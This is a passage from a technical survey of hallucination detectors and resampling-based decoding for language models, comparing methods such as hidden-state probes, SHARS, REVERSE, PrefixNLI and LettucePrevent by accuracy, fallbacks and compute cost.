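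The paper calls these signals "internal states", a phrase that elsewhere usually means the hidden states inside the network. The finding doesn't cover those. The researchers' explanation is that token probability measures the model's confidence in how it words a claim rather than in whether the claim is true. The same paper shows that methods with more information do better. These are the balanced accuracies, which average the share of true claims and the share of false claims that the detector judges correctly, so guessing scores 50%:

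| Method | Broad factual answers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a probability | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT with 20 samples | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| Asking the model "True or False" | 69.9% | 72.3% |
| Classifier on hidden states | 74.4% | 77.0% |
| Model fine-tuned to judge claims | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuning with explanations and extra questions (RATE-FT) | 79.6% | 80.9% |

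The hidden-state classifier scored 71.1% when trained on the broad answers and tested on biographies, so some of its accuracy depended on the test text being similar to its training text.

Even 80% accuracy is less useful than it sounds when the model is mostly right. Of the claims that the search could settle, 91.5% were true. If a detector judged 79.6% of true claims and 79.6% of false claims correctly, 97.7% of the claims it passed would be true, up from 91.5%, but so would about three quarters of the claims it rejected. A resampling system would therefore mostly replace correct text.

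Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report a more optimistic result in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to detect hallucinated entities such as names, dates and citations by scoring each token as the model writes it. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled the entities in the training answers as supported or not. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while a LoRA probe also adds a small set of trained parameters to the model. These parameters make detection more accurate but can alter what the model writes unless training penalises such changes.

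Obeso and colleagues also report how many hallucinated entities each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. In the terms used above, this means $s$ = 0.9, and $f$ is the share of hallucinated entities that the detector missed. The last two columns of the table apply the rejection formula to their figures for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Detector | AUROC | Hallucinated entities that pass | Accepted text that is clean, clean rate 50% | Accepted text that is clean, clean rate 2% |
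|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA probe | 90.5% | 28% | 76% | 6% |
| Linear probe | 86.7% | 35% | 72% | 5% |
| Semantic entropy | 71.4% | 61% | 60% | 3% |
| Token entropy | 71.2% | 70% | 56% | 3% |
| LoRA probe on short trivia answers | 98.3% | 5% | 95% | 26% |

The probes are clearly better than the older methods on long text, and they add almost nothing to generation time. They also worked well on medical questions that weren't in the training data, where the LoRA probe had an AUROC of 90.6%. But they are still much less accurate on long text than on short answers. Where the model rarely has the right answer, rejection with the best probe would still accept mostly false text.

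These figures are for single entities. A sentence that names several true entities is more likely to be rejected than a sentence that names one, as with the facts in SHARS. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the probes don't explicitly target false relations between real entities, such as the right painter with the wrong museum. The true accuracy of the probes is also uncertain because the labels contain errors. In a test with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the mistakes and flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

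The two papers also disagree about how well simple uncertainty measures work. Obeso and colleagues found that token entropy had an AUROC of 71% to 74%, well above guessing, on prompts from the same collection, LongFact. They scored entities in the original text, while the other paper used a much smaller sample and scored claims that the model had extracted from the text. Neither difference fully explains the gap, since focusing on the tokens that name entities didn't help in the smaller study.

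Other work supports the view that hidden states contain a useful signal. Han, Band and colleagues found in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* that hidden states predict factuality well in long text, and that using them with a single sample works about as well as methods that need many. HalluSE, the detector in SHARS, takes the older, sampling-based approach. It has an AUROC of 72.9% on long biographies, compared with 66.2% for plain semantic entropy, according to the Paper Notes summary.

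Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers stayed about 10 AUROC points behind on long text, however many short examples they had. Probes trained on long text lost less than five points on short answers. A probe trained on one model could also detect errors in another model's text, usually scoring within two to four points of its result on its own model's text. Lookback Lens also transferred from one Llama 2 model to another, but it needed a mapping between their attention heads. A probe needs no mapping, but the model it was trained on has to process the other model's text, which takes extra computation.

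Most of these detectors judge each statement separately, so they can miss inconsistencies between distant parts of an answer. In *Hallucination Detection in Long-Form Text Generated by LLMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead link distant facts through shared entities and check the text as a whole. They report better results than existing detectors across several models. During decoding, however, such a check could use only the text written so far.

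### What to do when nothing passes

All of the systems need a fallback, because some points have no clean candidate and others have one that the detector rejects. They use four main ones:

| Fallback | Systems | What the reader gets | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the least bad candidate | Lookback Lens, Sample & Select, HaloProbe | Complete text with no warning | Where the detector often rejects clean text | Errors look the same as checked text |
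| Leave the chunk out, or stop | SHARS, Token-Guard | Shorter text or no answer | Open-ended answers that don't need every fact | True statements disappear too |
| Go further back | REVERSE, after ten failed attempts in a row | A different sentence | Where earlier wording forces a claim the model can't make correctly | The program throws away accepted text and may return to the same gap |
| Flag the text | REVERSE, after 50 failed attempts in total | Complete text with a warning | Where a reader can check the answer | Errors that passed the detector have no warning |

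The example with two kinds of points shows how the fallbacks differ. With three attempts per chunk, the program reaches its fallback at about 25 of every 100 points. If it keeps one of the failed drafts, the reader gets 100 chunks, of which 51 are clean. If it leaves these chunks out, the reader gets 75 chunks, of which 51 are still clean because the failed drafts were almost all wrong. If it keeps a draft but flags it, about 99% of the flags are correct, but they cover only half of the errors because the other half passed the detector.

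Leaving text out looks like the best choice here, but this depends on a sharp divide between what the model knows and what it doesn't. If the clean rate were 50% everywhere, about 9% of chunks would fail three times, and roughly one failed draft in nine would be clean, so omission would lose more true text. A stricter detector would increase the loss. When Wu and colleagues lowered REVERSE's threshold to a tenth of its usual value, it mentioned about half as many real objects.

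Obeso and colleagues tested the simplest form of abstention. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. A program stopped the model and declined to answer as soon as any token's score exceeded a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose, but meaningfully reducing the hallucination rate also eliminated about half of the correct answers, which the researchers regard as impractical where users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. Resampling once or twice before abstaining might recover some of those answers, but they didn't test this.

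Going further back is the only fallback in the table that can raise the clean rate. If the accepted text is "The museum bought the painting for" and the model doesn't know the price, every continuation is likely to be wrong or vague. Returning to "The museum" lets the model write that a public appeal raised the money. SHARS gets a similar effect by moving forward from a rejected sentence instead of going back. Neither method helps if the user asked for the price.

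Selection can also use these fallbacks, although Lookback Lens and HaloProbe always keep a candidate. A program could flag or omit the chunk if even the best of the eight scores falls below a threshold. This adds no sampling, but the scores would have to be comparable between points in the text, as they must be for rejection.

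## What the extra sampling costs

Drawing eight candidates per chunk makes it more likely that one of them is clean, but the model has to write all eight. This adds generated tokens, waiting time for the user, and calls to the detector, which don't rise together. A method that samples few tokens can still be slow. The server can also be expensive to run even when the method feels fast to a single user.

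### A 400-token answer, chunk by chunk

Suppose a program writes a 400-token answer in eight-token chunks, with k = 8 candidates per chunk. In each of the 50 rounds, the model samples 64 tokens and the program keeps eight. Over the whole answer, the model samples 3,200 tokens and the program discards 2,800 of them.

Resampling increases the wait much less than the computation, because a GPU, the graphics processor that usually runs a language model, can extend eight candidates at the same time. The answer still takes about 400 sequential steps, as in ordinary decoding. The detector adds a pause after each round, because the program must choose a chunk before the next round can start. If one check takes as long as generating one token, the 50 pauses lengthen the wait by an eighth. If it takes as long as generating eight tokens, the wait doubles.

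The table compares this with other ways of producing the same answer:

| Method | Tokens sampled | Token steps in sequence | Texts the detector scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Best of eight for each chunk | 3,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Best of eight whole answers | 3,200 | 400 | 8 |
| Rejection, clean rate 90% | 480 | 480 | 60 |
| Rejection, clean rate 20% | 1,160 | 1,160 | 145 |

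The rejection rows use the detector from the earlier calculations, which needs an average of 1.2 drafts per chunk at a clean rate of 90% and 2.9 at 20%. At a clean rate of 20%, rejection samples about a third as many tokens as selection, but the user waits almost three times as long because rejection draws its drafts one after another.

### Shared prompts and busy servers

These counts assume that the model processes the prompt once for all candidates. When a transformer processes a token, it computes numbers (keys and values) that later tokens use for attention, and the program can cache them. If the prompt contains a 1,000-token article, a model with a cache processes the article once and then the 3,200 sampled tokens, 4,200 in all. If it reprocessed the article and the accepted text for every candidate in every round, it would process about 480,000 tokens.

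Sharing cached tokens between candidates also saves memory. In the last round, the cache holds the article, the 392 accepted tokens and eight short candidates, for a total of 1,456 tokens. Eight whole answers would share only the article, so they would need room for 4,200 tokens by the end.

The extra time needed to generate more candidates depends on how busy the GPU is. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) points out that when a GPU generates only a few sequences at once, memory access tends to limit its speed and part of its computing capacity sits idle. A person running a model on their own machine can use that idle capacity, so generating eight candidates may take little longer than generating one.

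A provider with many customers has no spare capacity for the extra candidates. If a server can handle 64 sequences at once, it can serve 64 users with one candidate each or eight users with eight each. Those eight users get their answers about as quickly as before, but everyone else has to wait unless the provider buys more GPUs. Response times measured on an otherwise idle machine don't include this wait or the price of the extra GPUs.

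### Whole answers and chunks at the same price

Choosing the best of eight whole answers also takes 3,200 sampled tokens and about 400 steps. Choosing chunk by chunk takes the same amount of generation but allows far more combinations, as in the earlier four-sentence example. Here there are 8⁵⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁵.

This flexibility requires 400 detector calls instead of eight. Each candidate is also harder to classify because it is only an eight-token fragment. However, a chunk-by-chunk system can show the user its first words after one round, while a system that compares whole answers must wait until all eight are complete.

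*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* describes a way to improve whole-answer selection. Ordinary best-of-n leaves much of the GPU's memory empty at first because the drafts are still short. This method therefore starts with more drafts than it has memory to finish. Each time memory is nearly full, a reward model (a model that scores the quality of a text) ranks the unfinished drafts, and the program continues only the better ones. The method still selects whole drafts, so it can't combine parts of different ones.

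### What the detector adds

A linear classifier on signals that the model already computes adds almost no computation. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard estimate of about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token processed, or 14 billion per token for a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model. Lookback Lens averages the attention weights of 1,024 heads over the article and the answer, which takes about 4 billion operations for all 3,200 sampled tokens, less than the model needs to process one token.

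An entailment model has to read the document as well as the candidate. The table estimates the extra work for the example above, using a detector with 1.23 billion parameters, the size that Harary and colleagues use:

| Detector | Extra arithmetic, relative to the 7B model's own |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on attention | less than 0.01% |
| Entailment model, article cached | about 18% |
| Entailment model, rereading everything for each candidate | about 20 times |

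Caching is only possible if later words don't change how the detector processes earlier ones. This holds for models that process text strictly from left to right, as text generators do. Many detectors instead use encoders, which let each word attend to the words after it, so a new chunk changes the processing of everything before it.

Operation counts overstate the slowdown, because a GPU can run many small checks in one batch. The method from Harary and colleagues checks about six possible next tokens at each step. They calculated that it takes seven times as much arithmetic as plain decoding with a 1B model, but they measured a slowdown of 2.4 times in one test and 2.8 to 2.9 times in their main results. Their calculation already assumes that the document is cached, so batching probably accounts for most of the difference.

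Semantic entropy takes far more compute, because the model has to answer questions about every fact. Suppose a 25-token sentence contains four facts, and the model samples ten answers of ten tokens to each of two questions per fact. Checking the sentence then takes 800 tokens, or 32 for each token of text. The detector also has to extract the facts, write the questions and compare the answers with each other, using up to 90 entailment checks per question.

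SHARS is in the same range, using roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding, according to the Paper Notes summary of the work by Li and colleagues. This figure is second-hand, so it is reliable only as an order of magnitude. The summary also reports that SHARS needs two to three times less computation than Self-Endorse for the same precision. Rewriting keeps the good facts in a mixed sentence and also saves time. Without it, SHARS was 1.55 to 1.60 times slower, even though it answered far fewer prompts.

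*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that detectors that rely on repeated sampling need several times as much compute as generation, while using a strong language model as a judge adds a charge for every query. *Decoding Memories* (2025) reduces the compute needed for sampling by reusing cached computation when several answers begin with the same words. It also gradually lowers the temperature, so that words outside the actual answer vary less and more of the computation can be reused. Hidden-state probes avoid the extra sampling because they need only one draft.

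### Drawing again only after a flag

Most chunks don't need eight candidates. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 27 usable candidates for one step of a math solution and had the model continue from each one 16 times. The median candidate led to a correct final answer 94% of the time, and only two did so half the time or less. Sampling several candidates at every step would mostly replace good steps with other good steps.

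Self-Step Rejection (SSR) draws one candidate at a time. The same model scores it with a small set of added parameters switched on, and the program samples again only if the score is too low. To limit the extra computation, the program keeps the highest-scoring attempt once a step reaches a fixed number of attempts, and it accepts all later candidates once the whole solution reaches a fixed number of rejections.

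The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, in per cent, with the number of generated tokens relative to a single solution in brackets. The last column is the best of five methods that sample up to eight complete solutions:

| Model | Single solution | Rejecting steps at random | SSR | Best method using whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 | 54.5 (1.14×) | 64.6 (1.21×) | 65.1 (8.24×) |
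| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1 | 20.9 (1.26×) | 30.5 (1.40×) | 32.5 (8.06×) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7 | 60.3 (1.14×) | 66.8 (1.28×) | 70.6 (7.34×) |

SSR achieved 73% to 95% of the gain from sampling whole solutions, with 3% to 6% as many extra tokens. The random column gives results for rejecting steps at random, a control that Lookback Lens, SHARS and REVERSE lack. Random rejection didn't help Qwen3 and hurt the DeepSeek model, so the gains for those two models come from choosing which steps to reject. For gpt-oss-20b, random rejection accounts for more than a third of the improvement.

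The token counts leave out the scoring passes, so the total compute is somewhat higher. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to factual text. Resampling can often correct a mistake in a proof, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as where a painter trained.

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) applies rejection to fixed-length segments and examines what happens when a server handles many users at once. It was built to make answers more helpful and less harmful, and its scorer is a reward model for those qualities, not a hallucination detector. Because it checks the text every K tokens, each rejection wastes at most K tokens. It resamples a segment that fails and accepts whatever it has after 20 candidates, so a 128-token answer with 32-token segments requires at most 2,560 sampled tokens.

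Quamar and colleagues compare this with CARDS, which ends a segment when the model becomes uncertain, so segments differ in length. Suppose four users share a GPU and their segments are 6, 10, 14 and 40 tokens long. If the program scores them together, all four wait for the longest, and 90 of the 160 available token slots stay empty. With equal segments, nobody waits for anyone else. They measured speed with 64 users at once:

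| Method | Accepted tokens per second | Tokens wasted per rejection | Win rate against plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 210 | none | 50.0% |
| CARDS | 120.5 | 45.2 | 51.5% |
| STARS, K = 15 | 185 | 15 | 51.2% |
| STARS, K = 30 | 195 | 30 | 50.8% |

The 7% to 12% loss in speed seems very small for a method that runs a 7B reward model at every segment, but the win rate in the same test was 51% on 300 prompts, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. In a separate comparison that counted ties in STARS's favour, STARS scored 60.2% and CARDS 64.5% with Llama 7B. The speed test may therefore have used a setting in which the program rarely rejected anything.

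Waiting also matters in hallucination detection. Lookback Lens and HaloProbe use fixed-length chunks, which suit a busy server, while Sample & Select and SHARS evaluate sentences, which would end at different times for different users.

### Penalising single tokens

Another way to avoid discarding text is to intervene before the model chooses a token. PrefixNLI scores the possible next tokens against the document and makes unsupported ones less likely. An unfinished sentence is neither true nor false, so Harary and colleagues count a partial text as supported if the document would support some sensible way of completing it. For example, "The museum bought the painting for" counts as supported until the wrong price is added.

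Their detector, MiniTruePrefixes, is a 1B Llama model that they fine-tuned on partial sentences. If it gives a possible next token a probability $p$ of being supported that is below 0.5, the program lowers the token's score:

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + 5\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the model gives the wrong price a probability of 55% and the right one 45%, each as a single token, and the detector gives the wrong price a probability of 0.3. The penalty is −4.2, which cuts the wrong price's share to about 2%. Tokens that the detector gives a probability above 0.5 keep their scores, because early tests that also boosted well-supported tokens produced worse summaries.

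The detector is far from reliable on fragments. On partial sentences from RAGTruth, its F1 for unsupported text was 47.6%, up from 27.5% before the extra training. Even so, it produced better summaries in much less time than earlier methods that completed a temporary summary for every candidate token before scoring it. With a 1B generator, that approach took 114 seconds per XSum summary, while PrefixNLI took 4.8 seconds.

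*LettucePrevent* (2026), a Hugging Face article about Leon Beccard's master's thesis, describes a similar system that can skip most of the checks. If the model's most likely token has a probability above a chosen threshold, the program accepts it without running the detector. The simplest detector, which has no trained parameters, rejects any number in digits that doesn't occur in the source. It cut such numbers by 65% to 86% on three models and added 5% to 9% to the runtime. But it would accept £4.2m as the price of the museum's painting, because the source gives that figure as the insured value. It also blocks correctly calculated figures, such as a percentage change, if they aren't in the source.

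The trained detector, with 68 million parameters, is meant to catch other errors as well:

| Model | Program skips the check when the top token exceeds | Change in hallucinated spans | Added runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99% | −3.7%, not significant | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | +1.7%, not significant | 144% |
| Llama 2 7B | never skips | −26.6% | 742% |

Only the version that never skipped a check made a clear difference. The article attributes the difference mainly to how each model splits text into tokens, which has to match the detector's training. The models, thresholds and search settings all differ between rows, so the results can't show how much skipping checks reduces accuracy.

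Skipping has the same weakness as CoCoA's rule for drawing candidates, because the detector never checks errors that the model is confident about. Quamar and colleagues raise this objection to all methods that check only where the model is uncertain.

A small detector can add little decoding time. *REAL Sampling* (2024) runs a 70-million-parameter model alongside a 7B model at every step to adjust how much randomness to allow, which raised decoding time from 7.46 to 8.29 seconds, or 11%. LettucePrevent's detector is about the same size, but it scores several candidate tokens at each step, and the Llama 2 run also kept four drafts in progress. The number of checks and the quality of the software evidently affect decoding time more than the size of the detector does.

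### A larger model for the same compute

At an estimated two operations per parameter per token, sampling eight candidates per chunk from a 7B model takes as much arithmetic as generating the answer once with a 56B model. The larger model would need about eight times as much memory for its parameters, but it may make fewer errors without resampling.

PrefixNLI provides the most direct evidence, because Harary and colleagues ran models of three sizes, with and without guidance, on the same GPU. The table gives the share of summary sentences that a separate entailment model judged supported, and the time per summary:

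| Model | XSum | Seconds | CNN/DM | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 66.7% | 1.74 | 71.7% | 1.93 |
| 1B, guided | 74.8% | 4.84 | 79.2% | 5.67 |
| 3B | 76.2% | 3.10 | 80.1% | 4.46 |
| 3B, guided | 82.4% | 5.43 | 85.8% | 7.18 |
| 8B | 81.5% | 5.30 | 87.9% | 6.76 |
| 8B, guided | 87.0% | 7.23 | 90.8% | 9.20 |

According to the paper's abstract, the guided 3B model matches the faithfulness and runtime of the 8B model with half the memory. That is fair for XSum, but on CNN/DM the guided 3B model was 2.1 points worse and slightly slower. GPT-4.1 also rated the 8B model higher on both datasets. The guided 3B model does use less memory, since it and its detector together have about 4 billion parameters, and this could make it the better choice on a phone or laptop.

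Guidance was a poor use of time for the smallest model, since the unguided 3B model was faster than the guided 1B model and more faithful on both datasets. Guidance adds proportionally less runtime to larger generators because the detector stays the same size. It multiplied the runtime by almost three for the 1B model but by only 1.4 for the 8B model, where it added 5.5 points on XSum. The study didn't compare the guided 8B model with a larger unguided model that takes as long to run, which would settle whether the extra time was worthwhile.

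Lookback Lens allows a rougher comparison. Using guided decoding with eight candidates per chunk, the 7B model got 58.6% of XSum summaries right, compared with 52.9% for the 13B model with greedy decoding. On Natural Questions the two were level, at 74.2% and 74.0%. Guided decoding with the 7B model took about four times as much arithmetic as greedy decoding with the 13B model, and Chuang and colleagues did not test a larger model.

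Both experiments gave the model a document that contained the answer. Resampling probably compares best with using a larger model in this setting, because a small model can usually copy the right price on some of its attempts. When models write from memory, a larger one may have learned facts that the smaller one did not, which would raise the clean rate at the points where resampling fails.

### Costs in different units

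The published costs of the main systems are hard to set side by side:

| System | Reported cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, 7B | 20–30 seconds per example | no baseline time |
| CoCoA | about 1.3× the time per token | greedy decoding |
| REVERSE | 3.05× the tokens | no correction |
| SHARS | about 10–50× the computation, second-hand | greedy decoding |
| Token-Guard | 113 seconds per example | 10 seconds for chain-of-thought |
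| PrefixNLI | 1.4–2.9× the time per summary | same model without guidance |
| LettucePrevent, trained detector | 2.0–8.4× the runtime | same model without the detector |

Without a running time for greedy decoding, we can't tell how much Lookback Lens slows the model down. The slowdown could be small if the program ran all eight candidates in parallel, and would be about eightfold if it ran them one by one. REVERSE's figure counts tokens, but its corrections happen one after another, so the wait probably grows by a similar factor. Lookback Lens would still put more load on a server, because it generates eight times the tokens, compared with three times for REVERSE.

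The tasks also differ, so the ratio of overhead to accuracy in one row is a poor guide to the ratio in another. Only STARS reports speed with many simultaneous users, and it doesn't target hallucinations. A useful test would compare several of these methods with a larger model using greedy decoding, on the same GPU and documents and with the same time per answer, first with one user and then with 64.
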